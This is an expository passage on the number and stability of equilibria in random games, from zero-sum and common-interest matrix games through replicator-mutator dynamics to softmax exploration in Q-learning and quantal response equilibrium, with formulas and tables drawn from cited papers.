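A zero-sum game with continuous random payoffs has exactly one equilibrium with probability 1. Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, explain this by writing the players' optimal strategies as the solution to a linear optimisation problem, which has more than one solution only if its coefficients happen to satisfy an exact equation. For payoffs that can tie, such as +1 and −1 with equal chance, Zhou (2026) shows in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* that the probability of more than one equilibrium shrinks exponentially with n. Ties can create a great many pure equilibria when the players' payoffs are independent of each other, but they rarely create extra equilibria in a large zero-sum game.

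At the other extreme, Roberts derived the exact mean number of equilibria for common-interest games with payoffs drawn from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. This mean simplifies to the sum of C(N, k)²/C(2N − 1, k) over all support sizes k. The table compares it with the means for independent, normally distributed payoffs.

| Strategies per player | Zero-sum | Independent | Common interest |
|---|---|---|---|
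| 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.0 | 51 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.0 × 10^11 | 2.7 × 10^16 |

Roberts's proof helps explain the gap between the outer columns. If an equilibrium uses every strategy in a small game, it remains an equilibrium when the sign of one player's payoffs is reversed, because that player is still indifferent between all the strategies. So for any chosen supports, the zero-sum and common-interest games built from the same payoff table have the same candidate equilibria. The counts differ because of the strategies outside the supports. A candidate with a high payoff is hard for either player to improve on in a common-interest game, but in a zero-sum game a high payoff for one player is a low payoff for the other, who can probably find something better outside the support.

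Three-by-three games have on average three candidate equilibria in which each player uses two strategies. Of these, an average of 0.9 remain equilibria in the common-interest game and 0.6 in the zero-sum game. The difference is much larger for pure strategies, where on average 1.8 of the nine candidates remain in the common-interest game and 0.3 in the zero-sum game.

Berg and Weigt calculated how the mean number of equilibria grows with N, the number of strategies per player, when the two players' payoffs have correlation κ. The mean grows like exp(sN), where s rises steadily from 0 in zero-sum games (κ = −1) to 0.28 with independent payoffs (κ = 0) and about 0.36 with identical payoffs (κ = +1). At κ = +1, each extra strategy per player multiplies the mean number of equilibria by about 1.44. Players use a smaller fraction of their strategies as κ rises, because they concentrate on outcomes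 that suit them both. They use about 50% in zero-sum games, 32% with independent payoffs and 29% in Roberts's common-interest games.

At every κ, Berg and Weigt use the mean number of equilibria to approximate the typical number, an approach physicists call an annealed approximation. They compare it with complete listings of equilibria at N = 18 and describe the agreement as quite good for games that small. Other results support the curve at three points. The value at κ = −1 follows from the equilibrium being unique, McLennan and Berg's formula gives the value at κ = 0, and Roberts's exact result for a different payoff distribution corresponds to 0.376 at κ = +1. Between those points, the evidence is the approximation and the N = 18 comparison.

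Galla's *Two-population replicator dynamics and number of Nash equilibria in random matrix games* studies the same question by adding a penalty for concentrating on a few strategies. The penalty lowers a strategy's payoff in proportion to how often the player uses it, and equals 2u when the player uses all strategies equally. Payoffs are scaled so that their standard deviation across strategies is 1 against an opponent who mixes evenly. In large games, if u exceeds (1 + κ)/(2√2), only one equilibrium remains and the replicator dynamics converge to it. This threshold is 0.35 for independent payoffs (κ = 0) and twice that, 0.71, for common interest (κ = 1). In a zero-sum game (κ = −1), the equilibrium is unique without a penalty. The equilibrium that remains under a penalty is an equilibrium of the penalised game and may not be one of the original game.

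### When several equilibria do harm

Some zero-sum games have several equilibria, but in two-player games they all give the same payoffs, and each player can choose an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the other has in mind. Suppose the players use x and y at one equilibrium and x′ and y′ at another. Since x is a best reply to y, the row player earns at least as much from x against y as from x′ against y. Since y′ is a best reply to x′, it minimizes the row player's payoff from x′, so x′ earns at least as much against y as against y′. The row player therefore does at least as well at the first equilibrium as at the second. Swapping the two equilibria in the argument gives the reverse, so their payoffs are equal. It also follows that x′ and y form an equilibrium with the same payoff.

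A four-strategy game from Zhou's paper illustrates this. Strategies 1 and 2 draw with each other, as do 3 and 4. Strategy 3 wins 1 from strategy 1 but loses 2 to strategy 2, while strategy 4 loses 2 to strategy 1 and wins 1 from strategy 2. Any mixture of 1 and 2 that uses each at least a third of the time guarantees an average payoff of at least zero, so there are infinitely many equilibria. One training run might produce an agent that plays strategy 1 a third of the time and strategy 2 otherwise, another run might produce one that plays strategy 1 two thirds of the time, and neither agent could exploit the other.

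The two agents could still get different results against a weaker opponent. Against one that always plays strategy 3, the first agent averages 1 and the second averages 0. Against one that always plays strategy 4, the averages are reversed. All the equilibria guarantee the same payoff, but a trainer who cares about beating weak opponents may prefer one to another.

The argument also does not extend to three players. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if one adds a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two's total. A stag hunt with such a player added still has one equilibrium that is good for the original two players and one that is bad for them.

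In common-interest games, agents can lose payoff by settling on a poor equilibrium or by settling on different ones. When two agents have ten strategies each and payoffs are normally distributed, the best outcome averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean payoff, while pure equilibria average about 1.8. Pairing two agents that learned different pure equilibria in separate training runs produces an outcome that is not an equilibrium, because no two pure equilibria share a row or column. Their payoff is then, on average, slightly below that of a randomly chosen outcome, even though each agent correctly plays its part in a good equilibrium.

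## Does mutation create equilibria or remove them?

Mutation means that some offspring do not inherit their parent's strategy. Exploration in a learning algorithm, such as softmax choice, has a similar effect because it preserves strategies that selection alone would eliminate. In published counts for random games, mutation raises the average number of interior rest points, where every strategy is present. But most of the extra points already existed on the boundary, where at least one strategy is absent, and mutation only moved them inside. A small amount of mutation lowers the total number of rest points.

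### From payoffs to the roots of a polynomial

Suppose there is no mutation, and the members of a large population meet in random groups of d, where each plays A or B. An A player whose group includes k other A players gets a payoff of a_k, and a B player whose group includes k A players gets b_k. Let β_k = a_k − b_k, and let x be the share of A in the population. *On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game* (Duong and Han, 2014) reduces finding the interior rest points of this game to a question about polynomials.

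The chance that exactly k of a player's d − 1 partners play A is C(d−1, k) x^k (1−x)^(d−1−k). The average advantage of A over B is therefore

g(x) = Σ β_k C(d−1, k) x^k (1−x)^(d−1−k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1.

Under the replicator dynamics dx/dt = x(1−x)g(x), so the interior rest points are the values of x between 0 and 1 at which g(x) = 0. Dividing by (1−x)^(d−1) and writing t = x/(1−x) for the ratio of A players to B players gives

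Σ β_k C(d−1, k) t^k = 0.

As x runs from 0 to 1, t runs from 0 to infinity, so each positive root corresponds to one interior rest point. Random payoffs make the coefficients random, so the mean number of interior rest points equals the mean number of positive roots of a random polynomial. No general formula gives the roots of polynomials of degree five or more, but one can find this mean without solving for the roots.

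The formula that does this comes from a 1995 paper by Alan Edelman and Eric Kostlan. For normally distributed coefficients with mean zero,

mean number of positive roots = (1/π) ∫ √(A(t)M(t) − B(t)²) / M(t) dt, for t from 0 to ∞.

Here M(t) is the variance of the polynomial at t, A(t) is the variance of its derivative, and B(t) is the covariance between the two. The integral is the length of a curve on a sphere. Multiplying each power of t by the standard deviation of its coefficient gives a list of numbers that defines a direction in space, and this direction traces the curve as t grows. The random coefficients define another direction, and the polynomial has a root whenever the two directions are perpendicular, so a longer curve gives more roots on average.

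With two players, the polynomial is β₀ + β₁t. Then M = 1 + t², A = 1 and B = t, so the integrand is 1/(1 + t²), the integral is π/2, and the mean is 0.5. This agrees with the direct count, in which half of random symmetric two-strategy games had a rest point with both strategies present. With three players, Duong and Han get a mean of 0.77.

### How the count grows with the group

In a symmetric game, a player's payoff depends only on how many partners play A. Can, Duong and Pham (2022) proved in *On the expected number of real roots of random polynomials* that the mean number of interior rest points in these games approaches √((d−1)/2) as the group size d grows.

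In an asymmetric game, payoffs also depend on which partners play A, for example because partners have different roles. The coefficient of t^k is then a sum of C(d−1, k) independent payoff differences, one for each arrangement of the partners. Its variance is C(d−1, k), compared with C(d−1, k)² in a symmetric game. Duong and Han (2023), in *Random evolutionary games and random polynomials*, recognised these as Kostlan-Shub-Smale polynomials, a well-studied family. The variances now add up to M(t) = (1 + t²)^(d−1), and the quantity under the integral simplifies to √(d−1)/(1 + t²). The mean is exactly √(d−1)/2 for every group size.

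| Players | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 101 | about 7 | 5 | 100 |

Large groups therefore have far fewer interior rest points than they could have. Duong and Han also give a formula for asymmetric games with n strategies, (d−1)^((n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1). For two players it reduces to 2^(1−n), the same probability as in McLennan's count of fully mixed equilibria. For larger groups with more than two strategies, the formula requires the payoff differences to be independent. Independent payoffs don't guarantee this, because every difference involves the payoffs of the same reference strategy.

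The assumption of normal payoffs matters less. For large asymmetric groups with two strategies, Duong and Han prove that other distributions with the same mean and variance lead to the same growth, as long as extreme payoffs are not too common. Whether this also holds for symmetric games is an open problem, according to their 2024 review.

Independence between payoffs matters much more. A strategy that does well in one group may do well in most groups, which makes the β_k positively correlated. Duong, Tran and Han (2017) calculated in *On the expected number of internal equilibria in random evolutionary games* that any fixed correlation strictly between 0 and 1 slows the growth from d^(1/2) to d^(1/4). A shared component shifts the whole of g(x) up or down, so it crosses zero less often. At a correlation of 1, one strategy is better in every group, so there are no interior rest points.

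The location of the rest points also changes with group size. Duong and Han (2015), in *Analysis of the expected density of internal equilibria*, derive the density of rest points over x. With two players, interior rest points are twice as dense at x = 1/2 as near the ends. With 101 players, their formulas give a density of about 4.5 per unit of x in the middle and 32 at the ends, so the rest points are concentrated in populations where nearly everyone plays the same strategy, which are also the populations that mutation affects most.

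### Stable and unstable rest points alternate

With two strategies, the population can only move up or down a line, and dx/dt keeps the same sign between neighboring rest points. Just above a stable rest point, x is falling, so it moves away from the next rest point up, which must be unstable from that side. Stable and unstable rest points therefore alternate, end points included, except in the rare case where g(x) touches zero without crossing it. The three rest points of the stag hunt follow this pattern.

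On average, half of the interior rest points are stable. Duong and colleagues show this by reversing the sign of every β_k, which leaves the rest points in place but makes stable ones unstable and unstable ones stable. Since a game and its reversal are equally likely draws, each interior rest point is as likely to be stable as not. Each of the two end points is also stable with probability 1/2, so the mean number of stable rest points is 1 plus half the mean number of interior ones, or 1.25 for two players.

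When the population can move in more than one dimension, fewer than half of the rest points may be stable. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) studies two populations with two strategies each. If individuals play both within and between populations, an interior rest point exists in 22% of games with independent normal payoffs, and a quarter of these points are stable. If each population plays only against the other, like two separate learners, an interior rest point exists in a quarter of games and is never stable, as the populations either circle it or move away.

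### The replicator-mutator equation

In the standard model of mutation, each strategy produces offspring in proportion to its share and its payoff, and some of the offspring switch. Let f_j be the average payoff of strategy j, f̄ the average payoff in the population, and q_ji the probability that the offspring of a j player plays i. The replicator-mutator equation is

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j q_ji − x_i f̄.

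The sum counts all the new i players, including mutants from other strategies, and the last term keeps the shares adding up to 1. With two strategies and the same mutation probability q in both directions, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1−x)(f_A − f_B) + q[(1−x)f_B − x f_A].

The first term is the replicator dynamics. The second is the flow of mutants from B to A, minus the flow from A to B. Each flow depends on the payoff of the strategy it comes from, because more successful players have more offspring and so more mutants.

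Duong and Han (2019), in *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games*, applied the root-counting method to this equation. Mutation raises the degree of the polynomial from d − 1 to d + 1. It also correlates neighbouring coefficients, because they now share payoffs, but the Edelman-Kostlan formula accounts for this. For independent, mean-zero normal payoffs, they found that the average number of interior rest points was higher at every positive q they tried than at q = 0, and highest when q was positive but close to zero. They checked the formula against averages from a million random games per setting. They concluded that mutation makes behaviour more diverse.

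This conclusion may need care, because their average jumps as soon as q rises above zero, however slightly. An arbitrarily small change in the dynamics can hardly produce new kinds of behaviour, so the jump must have another source. They left this problem for future work.

### Random social dilemmas

Duong and Han also studied four familiar two-player games in which A means cooperate and B means defect. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A defector who meets a cooperator gets T, and the cooperator gets S. In their random stag hunts, T is uniform between 0 and 1 and S is uniform between −1 and 0. These ranges fix the ranking of the payoffs, and therefore the type of dilemma, but not the exact values. *On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics* (2023) extends the approach to dilemmas with noisy payoffs.

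A random stag hunt has exactly two rest points with probability q/(2(1−q)), which is 5.6% at q = 0.1. The formula follows from what happens when cooperators are rare. To a first approximation, their share then changes at the rate

dx/dt ≈ x[(1−q)S + qT].

Cooperators earn S and pass on their strategy with probability 1 − q. Defectors who meet a cooperator earn T, and a fraction q of the resulting offspring cooperate. If S(1 − q) + qT is positive, all-defect is unstable and the population settles at the one other rest point. For a given T, this happens when −S is less than qT/(1 − q). Since −S is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability is the average of qT/(1 − q), which is q/(2(1 − q)) because T averages 1/2.

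In a prisoner's dilemma, T is between 1 and 2 and averages 3/2, so the probability is three times as large, 3q/(2(1−q)), when q is at most 1/3. For larger q, the probability is 3 − 1/(2q(1−q)), which reaches 1 at q = 1/2.

In *Statistics of the number of equilibria in random social dilemma evolutionary games*, Duong and Han (2021) completed the picture with exact formulas for the chance of one and three rest points. For stag hunts, the formulas give these values:

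| Mutation probability q | One rest point | Two | Three | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 12.7% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 2.74 |
| 0.1 | 33.7% | 5.6% | 60.7% | 2.27 |
| 0.3 | 37.4% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |

When only one rest point is left, it is all-defect, so even 1% mutation removes the cooperative outcome from about one in eight random stag hunts. In most of these games, a defector facing a cooperator earns almost as much as a cooperator would, so selection favours cooperation only weakly.

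The last row rises because the equation at q = 1/2 reduces to dx/dt = (1/2 − x)f̄, which is zero at the even split and also wherever the average payoff f̄ is zero. One would expect the population to settle at the even split in any game, since at q = 1/2 an offspring's strategy doesn't depend on its parent's. But at the other rest points, the births in the model sum to zero, so no mutants appear. All-defect is one of these points, because mutual defection gives a payoff of exactly 0. In this parametrisation it remains a rest point at every q, even though mutation ought to introduce a few cooperators.

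Mutation sometimes creates rest points in these games. A prisoner's dilemma has two rest points when the mutation probability q is 0, and some have three when q is positive. According to the 2021 formulas, at most about 3% of random prisoner's dilemmas have three, and this maximum occurs when q is near 0.43.

### Following the rest points as mutation begins

We can explain the jump at q = 0 by following each rest point as q rises from zero. This calculation is separate from Duong and Han's. With two players, two strategies and payoffs drawn independently from a continuous distribution, there are on average 2.5 rest points without mutation. The two end points, all-A and all-B, are always rest points, and an interior one exists with probability 0.5. On average, 1.25 rest points are stable and 1.25 are unstable.

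A very small q barely moves an interior rest point, so those 0.5 survive. Near the all-B end, let b₀ be the payoff of a B player among B players and a₀ the payoff of a lone A player. To a first approximation,

dx/dt ≈ (a₀ − b₀)x + q b₀,

which is zero at x ≈ q b₀/(b₀ − a₀).

Suppose all payoffs are positive. If b₀ is greater than a₀, B is the best reply to itself, so all-B is stable and mutation moves the rest point inward to a small positive x. If b₀ is less than a₀, all-B is unstable and mutation moves the rest point to a negative x, which no population can have. The same happens at the other end. Each end point is stable with probability 1/2, so on average one of the two moves inward and one disappears.

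Mutation removes the unstable end points and moves the stable ones slightly inward. The mean number of rest points therefore falls from 2.5 to 1.5, while the mean number of stable ones stays at 1.25. All the remaining rest points are interior, so the mean interior count triples from 0.5 to 1.5.

The argument at the end points holds for any fixed number of players, so a sufficiently small q raises the mean number of interior rest points by one and lowers the mean total by one. How small q must be depends on the group size. A 101-player game has on average about 0.3 interior rest points within 1% of each end, and even modest mutation can move or remove them.

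The same rule gives the number of rest points in each of the four dilemmas. In a snowdrift game, each strategy is the best reply to the other. In a harmony game, cooperating is always better. The third column uses Duong and Han's payoffs, under which all-defect remains a rest point. The fourth adds the same positive constant to every payoff, and all-defect is then no longer a rest point.

| Game | No mutation | Very small q | Very small q, constant added | Stable in every case |
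|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmony | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The total changes from column to column, but the number of stable rest points never does. (In their 2019 paper, Duong and Han list the stag hunt among the games whose counts jump at q = 0. By their own formulas it does not, because a stag hunt has three rest points without mutation and the probability of three tends to 1 as q shrinks.)

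### Why negative payoffs change the count

Duong and Han's random multi-player games have normal payoffs with mean zero, so half the payoffs are negative. The rest point near all-B is still at x ≈ q b₀/(b₀ − a₀), but this is now positive either if b₀ is positive and greater than a₀, or if b₀ is negative and less than a₀. Each case has probability 3/8, so each end point moves inward with probability 3/4. The mean number of interior rest points therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2 × 3/4 = 2.0, which accounts for the jump. In larger groups, the mean also rises by 1.5 as soon as mutation begins.

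| Two players, two strategies | All rest points | Interior | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mutation | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Very small q, positive payoffs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Very small q, mean-zero normal payoffs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Some of the extra interior points exist only because the model fails when payoffs are negative. The flow of mutants from B to A is q(1−x)f_B. When f_B is negative, the flow reverses, and B players' mutations remove A players. At x = 0 there are no A players to remove, but dx/dt = q b₀ is still negative, so the share of A falls below zero. The same failure occurs at x = 1 if A players earn a negative payoff when everyone plays A. Only a quarter of two-player games with mean-zero normal payoffs avoid both failures.

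With positive payoffs, x rises at 0 and falls at 1, so the number of interior rest points must be odd, apart from borderline cases. If there are zero or two, the population can leave the range from 0 to 1 at one end.

At q = 1/2, games with normal payoffs still have a mean of 1.71 rest points, made up of the even split and an average of 0.71 points where the average payoff is zero. With positive payoffs, the even split would be the only rest point. The mean is therefore higher when mutation is rare in both versions of the model: 2.0 compared with 1.71 for normal payoffs, and 1.5 compared with 1 for positive payoffs. But rare mutation doesn't add stable outcomes in either version.

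### Adding a constant to every payoff

If reproduction requires positive payoffs, we can add a constant K to all of them. This doesn't change the replicator dynamics, or the Nash equilibria, since it doesn't affect which strategy is better against any opponent. But it adds qK(1−2x) to the replicator-mutator equation, which pulls the population towards an even split, and the pull gets stronger as K increases.

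The stag hunt introduced at the start, with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, shows how much this can matter. With q fixed at 0.01, its rest points are as follows.

| Payoffs | Rest points between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| As given | 0.010, 0.682 and 0.958 |
| 10 added to each | 0.063 |
| 3 subtracted from each | 0.665 and 0.990 |

All three versions have the same Nash equilibria and the same mutation probability, but they have three, one and two rest points respectively. Adding 10 removes the outcome in which nearly everyone plays A. Subtracting 3 makes the payoff for two B players negative, and the stable rest point near all-B moves to x = −0.005.

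The number of rest points under payoff-weighted mutation therefore depends on the scale of the payoffs. In biology that scale may be meaningful, since payoffs can represent numbers of offspring. When a game's payoff units are arbitrary, neither the scale nor the number of rest points at a given q is meaningful.

### Mutation that ignores payoffs

Additive mutation avoids the problem. It pulls the population towards a fixed mix of strategies at the same strength whatever the payoffs are. With two strategies,

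dx/dt = x(1−x)(f_A − f_B) + μ(c − x),

where μ is the strength of the pull and c is the share of A in the fixed mix. Adding a constant to all payoffs changes nothing here, because only the difference f_A − f_B appears.

The two forms of mutation are closely related. The term that a constant K adds to the payoff-weighted equation is an additive pull of strength 2qK towards an even split. *The stabilisation of equilibria in evolutionary game dynamics through mutation* (Bauer, Broom and Alonso, 2019) derives additive mutation this way, letting K grow while the mutation probability shrinks so that their product approaches a fixed value. In biological terms, every individual has a large background rate of reproduction, which the game changes only slightly.

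Weak additive mutation moves the rest point at the all-B end to x ≈ μc/(b₀ − a₀), which is positive only when b₀ > a₀, whether the payoffs are positive or negative. Each end point therefore moves inward only if it is stable. For two players, the mean number of rest points is 1.5 for any continuous payoff distribution, the same as for payoff-weighted mutation with positive payoffs.

*Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (Balabanova, Duong and Han, 2025) includes both kinds of mutation in one equation. In a public goods game, each member of a group of d can contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all members. Since r is smaller than d, each contributor gets back less from their contribution than they put in. Without mutation, the equation has two rest points, one where nobody contributes and one where everybody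 does. With both kinds of mutation, it has only one, where fewer than half the population contributes.

With payoff-weighted mutation alone, zero cooperation is still a rest point, because a group of defectors earns zero and so produces no mutants. A rest point with some cooperators exists only if the mutation probability q exceeds (d−r)/((d−2)r + d), where d is the group size and r is the multiplier. For a group of five and a multiplier of three, this threshold is 1/7, so a mutation probability of 10% leaves no cooperators. Additive mutation, however weak, keeps some cooperators in the population. In the same game with a contribution cost of 1, additive mutation of strength 0.02 towards an even split holds cooperation at about 2.4%.

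### Mutation limits

Bauer and colleagues consider several populations with any number of strategies, each following the replicator dynamics with additive mutation. Every rest point is then interior, because mutation reintroduces missing strategies. At a rest point, no strategy earns more than μ above its population's average, because a strategy with a larger advantage would grow faster than mutation could reduce it. As μ shrinks to zero, so does this margin, so the rest points can only approach Nash equilibria.

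Without mutation, a rest point may be far from any Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, for example, separate learners have five rest points, including two where the players choose different actions. Weak additive mutation removes those two and leaves three, one near each Nash equilibrium.

The effect is much larger with more strategies. When one population plays a random symmetric two-player game with ten strategies, the replicator dynamics have a rest point on a given set of k strategies with probability 2^(1−k). Adding this up over all sets gives 113 rest points on average. Only about 7.5 of them are Nash equilibria, by a calculation like McLennan's. Weak additive mutation leaves one rest point near each Nash equilibrium and removes the others.

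The exact position of each rest point depends on c, the mix towards which mutation pulls. To avoid depending on this choice, Bauer and colleagues call a Nash equilibrium a mutation limit if, for every c that includes all strategies, some sequence of rest points approaches it as μ goes to zero. They prove that every regular equilibrium, meaning one where the equations fixing its position are non-degenerate, is a mutation limit. Regular equilibria include every equilibrium at which each player would strictly lose by switching.

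Some games have no single equilibrium with this property. In one example from Bauer and colleagues, the row player has two identical strategies. The Nash equilibria form a continuous line, along which the row player's split of a total probability of 1/2 between the two copies varies. Selection favors neither copy, so mutation alone determines the split, in proportion to their shares in c. Bauer and colleagues therefore extend the definition to connected sets of equilibria and prove that every game has at least one mutation limit in this wider sense.

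A mutation limit is attracting if the rest points that approach it are stable whenever μ is small enough. Mutation can therefore make an existing equilibrium stable, an effect that counting rest points does not detect. Their example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with even odds. Without mutation, two populations that start elsewhere circle this equilibrium forever, as in Song and colleagues' games between separate populations.

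Without mutation, if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a population slightly displaced from the equilibrium circles it about once every 12.6 units of time. When c is an even split, additive mutation leaves the rotation unchanged but shrinks the displacement in proportion to e^(−μt), so the population spirals in. At μ = 0.01, the displacement halves in about 69 units of time, or five and a half circuits.

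Mutation does not stabilise every equilibrium. In a coordination game where both players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, the equilibrium in which both play each action half the time is also a mutation limit but is not attracting. A small displacement in which both populations lean the same way grows like e^(t/2) without mutation, and weak mutation only slows this growth to e^((1/2−μ)t). The two pure equilibria are attracting. Bauer and colleagues also note that weak mutation may be hard to detect by observing a population, because over a short period a slow inward spiral looks much like a permanent cycle.

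## Is exploration in a learning algorithm the same as mutation?

Exploration and mutation both push a learner towards strategies it rarely uses. Softmax exploration gives the same push as additive mutation when the learner is close to an even mix of strategies, but a much weaker one when a strategy is nearly absent. With enough of either, learning has only one rest point even if the game has several equilibria. In two-player zero-sum games, even a small amount can stop the learners from cycling.

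### From Q-learning to the replicator dynamics

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps an estimate Q_i of what each action i is worth. In a one-shot game that the agents repeat, it moves this estimate a fraction α of the way towards the latest reward each time it takes the action. Softmax choice, or Boltzmann exploration, turns the estimates into probabilities:

x_i = e^(Q_i/T) / Σ_k e^(Q_k/T).

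T is the exploration temperature. If two actions have estimates of 2 and 1, the learner picks the better one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 99.3% of the time at T = 0.2.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive the continuous-time version of this algorithm. If the estimates move in very small steps towards the average reward r_i, then dQ_i/dt = α(r_i − Q_i). Differentiating the softmax formula shows that x_i grows in proportion to how much faster Q_i rises than the average estimate does:

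(dx_i/dt)/x_i = (α/T)[(r_i − r̄) − (Q_i − Q̄)].

The bars denote averages weighted by the probabilities x. The softmax formula also implies that Q_i equals T ln x_i plus a constant that is the same for every action. Substituting this, and measuring time in units of T/α, gives

dx_i/dt = x_i(r_i − r̄) − T x_i(ln x_i − Σ_k x_k ln x_k).

The first term is the replicator dynamics. The second depends only on the learner's own probabilities, raising the low ones and lowering the high ones. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) shows that on its own this term always increases entropy, −Σ x_k ln x_k, which measures how evenly the learner spreads its choices.

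*A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003) called the two terms selection and mutation. Selection favours actions with higher payoffs and corresponds to exploitation, while mutation maintains variety and corresponds to exploration. Sato and Crutchfield's *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* derived the same equation from agents that add up their past rewards and forget a fixed fraction of the total each round. There the second term represents forgetting, and it vanishes for an agent with perfect memory. Galla and Farmer use a discrete-time form of this rule for large random games. It raises each probability to the power 1 − α, multiplies it by e^(β × payoff) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Its rest points are those of softmax choice with T = α/β, so faster forgetting has the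 same effect as a higher temperature.

The equation describes ordinary Q-learning only approximately, because it assumes that all the estimates are updated at the same rate. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so its estimates for rare actions lag behind. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes a correction called frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which divides each update by the probability of the action. Estimates for rare actions are still updated less often, but by larger amounts, so on average the learning follows the equation.

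### At the edge of the strategy space

We can write both softmax exploration and additive mutation as replicator dynamics with a bonus added to each strategy's payoff. For a strategy with share x_i, the bonus is T ln(1/x_i) under softmax exploration and μc_i/x_i under additive mutation, where c_i is the strategy's share in the fixed mix towards which mutation pulls.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) prove the softmax case in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*. They show that the bonus arises from adding T times the entropy to the learner's payoff. Many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms add this kind of entropy bonus to the reward. In a one-shot game, it gives the same interior rest points as softmax choice.

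When a strategy's share is 1%, softmax gives it a bonus of 4.6T, while additive mutation towards an even split of two strategies gives it a bonus of 50μ. At a share of one in a million, the bonuses are 13.8T and 500,000μ. A softmax learner can therefore settle much closer to a pure strategy. Near the all-B end of the stag hunt, A earns 2 less than B, so the rest point is where A's bonus equals 2. A's share there is about two in a billion under softmax with T = 0.1, compared with about 2.5% under additive mutation with μ = 0.1.

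A strategy with a share of exactly zero stays at zero in the softmax equation, because the equation multiplies the bonus by the share. This matters little in practice, because a learner with finite estimates gives every action a positive probability. Once a share is small enough, the bonus outweighs any payoff disadvantage, so the edges are unstable. Additive mutation introduces absent strategies directly, at the rate μc_i, but its bonus divides by the share, so *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) warns against combining it with learning rules that let a probability reach zero.

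Another common method, ε-greedy choice, takes the action with the highest estimated payoff with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. Each of n actions then has a probability of at least ε/n, however low its estimate. The learner's strategy jumps when a different action gets the highest estimate, and it may never settle. In matching pennies, for example, whichever actions the players favour, one of them would do better by switching. Kianercy and Galstyan cite an analysis in which ε-greedy learners sometimes failed to settle even in a prisoner's dilemma, where softmax learners always converge.

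| Rule | Effect on a strategy with a tiny share x | Most a player could gain by deviating at a rest point |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice or entropy bonus | Bonus of T ln(1/x) | T ln n |
| Additive mutation | Bonus of μc/x | μ |
| Payoff-weighted mutation, two strategies, positive payoffs | Bonus of q/x times the common strategy's payoff | q times the better strategy's payoff |
| ε-greedy choice | Share of at least ε/n | ε times the average cost of a random move, if the learners settle |

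The rest points are generally not Nash equilibria, but the bounds in the last column shrink to zero as the noise does. Bauer and colleagues proved the bound for additive mutation. The softmax bound follows from a description of the softmax rest points that economists developed separately.

### Quantal response equilibrium

At an interior rest point of the softmax equation, every player's strategy satisfies

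x_i = e^(r_i/T) / Σ_k e^(r_k/T),

where r_i is the payoff of action i against the other players' current strategies. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this condition in 1995 as quantal response equilibrium, a model of people who make mistakes but make costly ones less often. Each player responds to the others' actual behaviour, mistakes included.

Yang and colleagues give an equivalent definition, in which each player maximises payoff plus T times entropy. Switching to the best pure action would raise the payoff and reduce the entropy by at most ln n, where n is the number of actions. Since the switch cannot raise the total, it raises the payoff by at most T ln n. As T approaches zero, quantal response equilibria can therefore approach only Nash equilibria. As T grows, they approach an even mix of all actions.

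Players may earn more at a quantal response equilibrium than at any Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma that Skyrms uses, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating. At T = 1, each player cooperates 27% of the time and earns 2.27 on average, compared with 2 at the only Nash equilibrium. Exploration helps both players here because each benefits when the other cooperates by mistake.

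### How noise removes equilibria

Consider again the coordination game that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, now with a single policy playing both sides. If x is the probability of A, then A earns x and B earns 1 − x, so the softmax rule becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[2x − 1 − T ln(x/(1 − x))].

The even split, x = 1/2, is a rest point at every temperature T. The other rest points are where the line 2x − 1 crosses the curve T ln(x/(1 − x)). At x = 1/2, the line has slope 2 and the curve has slope 4T, and the curve gets steeper towards both ends. If T is less than 1/2, the curve is below the line just to the right of x = 1/2 but rises above it nearer x = 1, so they cross once on each side of the middle. At T = 0.25, the rest points are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. All three merge at T = 1/2.

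For additive mutation, let μ be the rate at which players of each strategy switch to the other. The rule is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1) + μ(1 − 2x) = (2x − 1)[x(1 − x) − μ].

The outer rest points satisfy x(1 − x) = μ. Since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, they merge with the middle rest point at μ = 1/4. Written in the earlier form μ(c − x) with c = 1/2, the mutation term at the merger has a coefficient of 1/2, which equals the critical temperature. The two values agree because the softmax term reduces to T(1/2 − x) near an even split.

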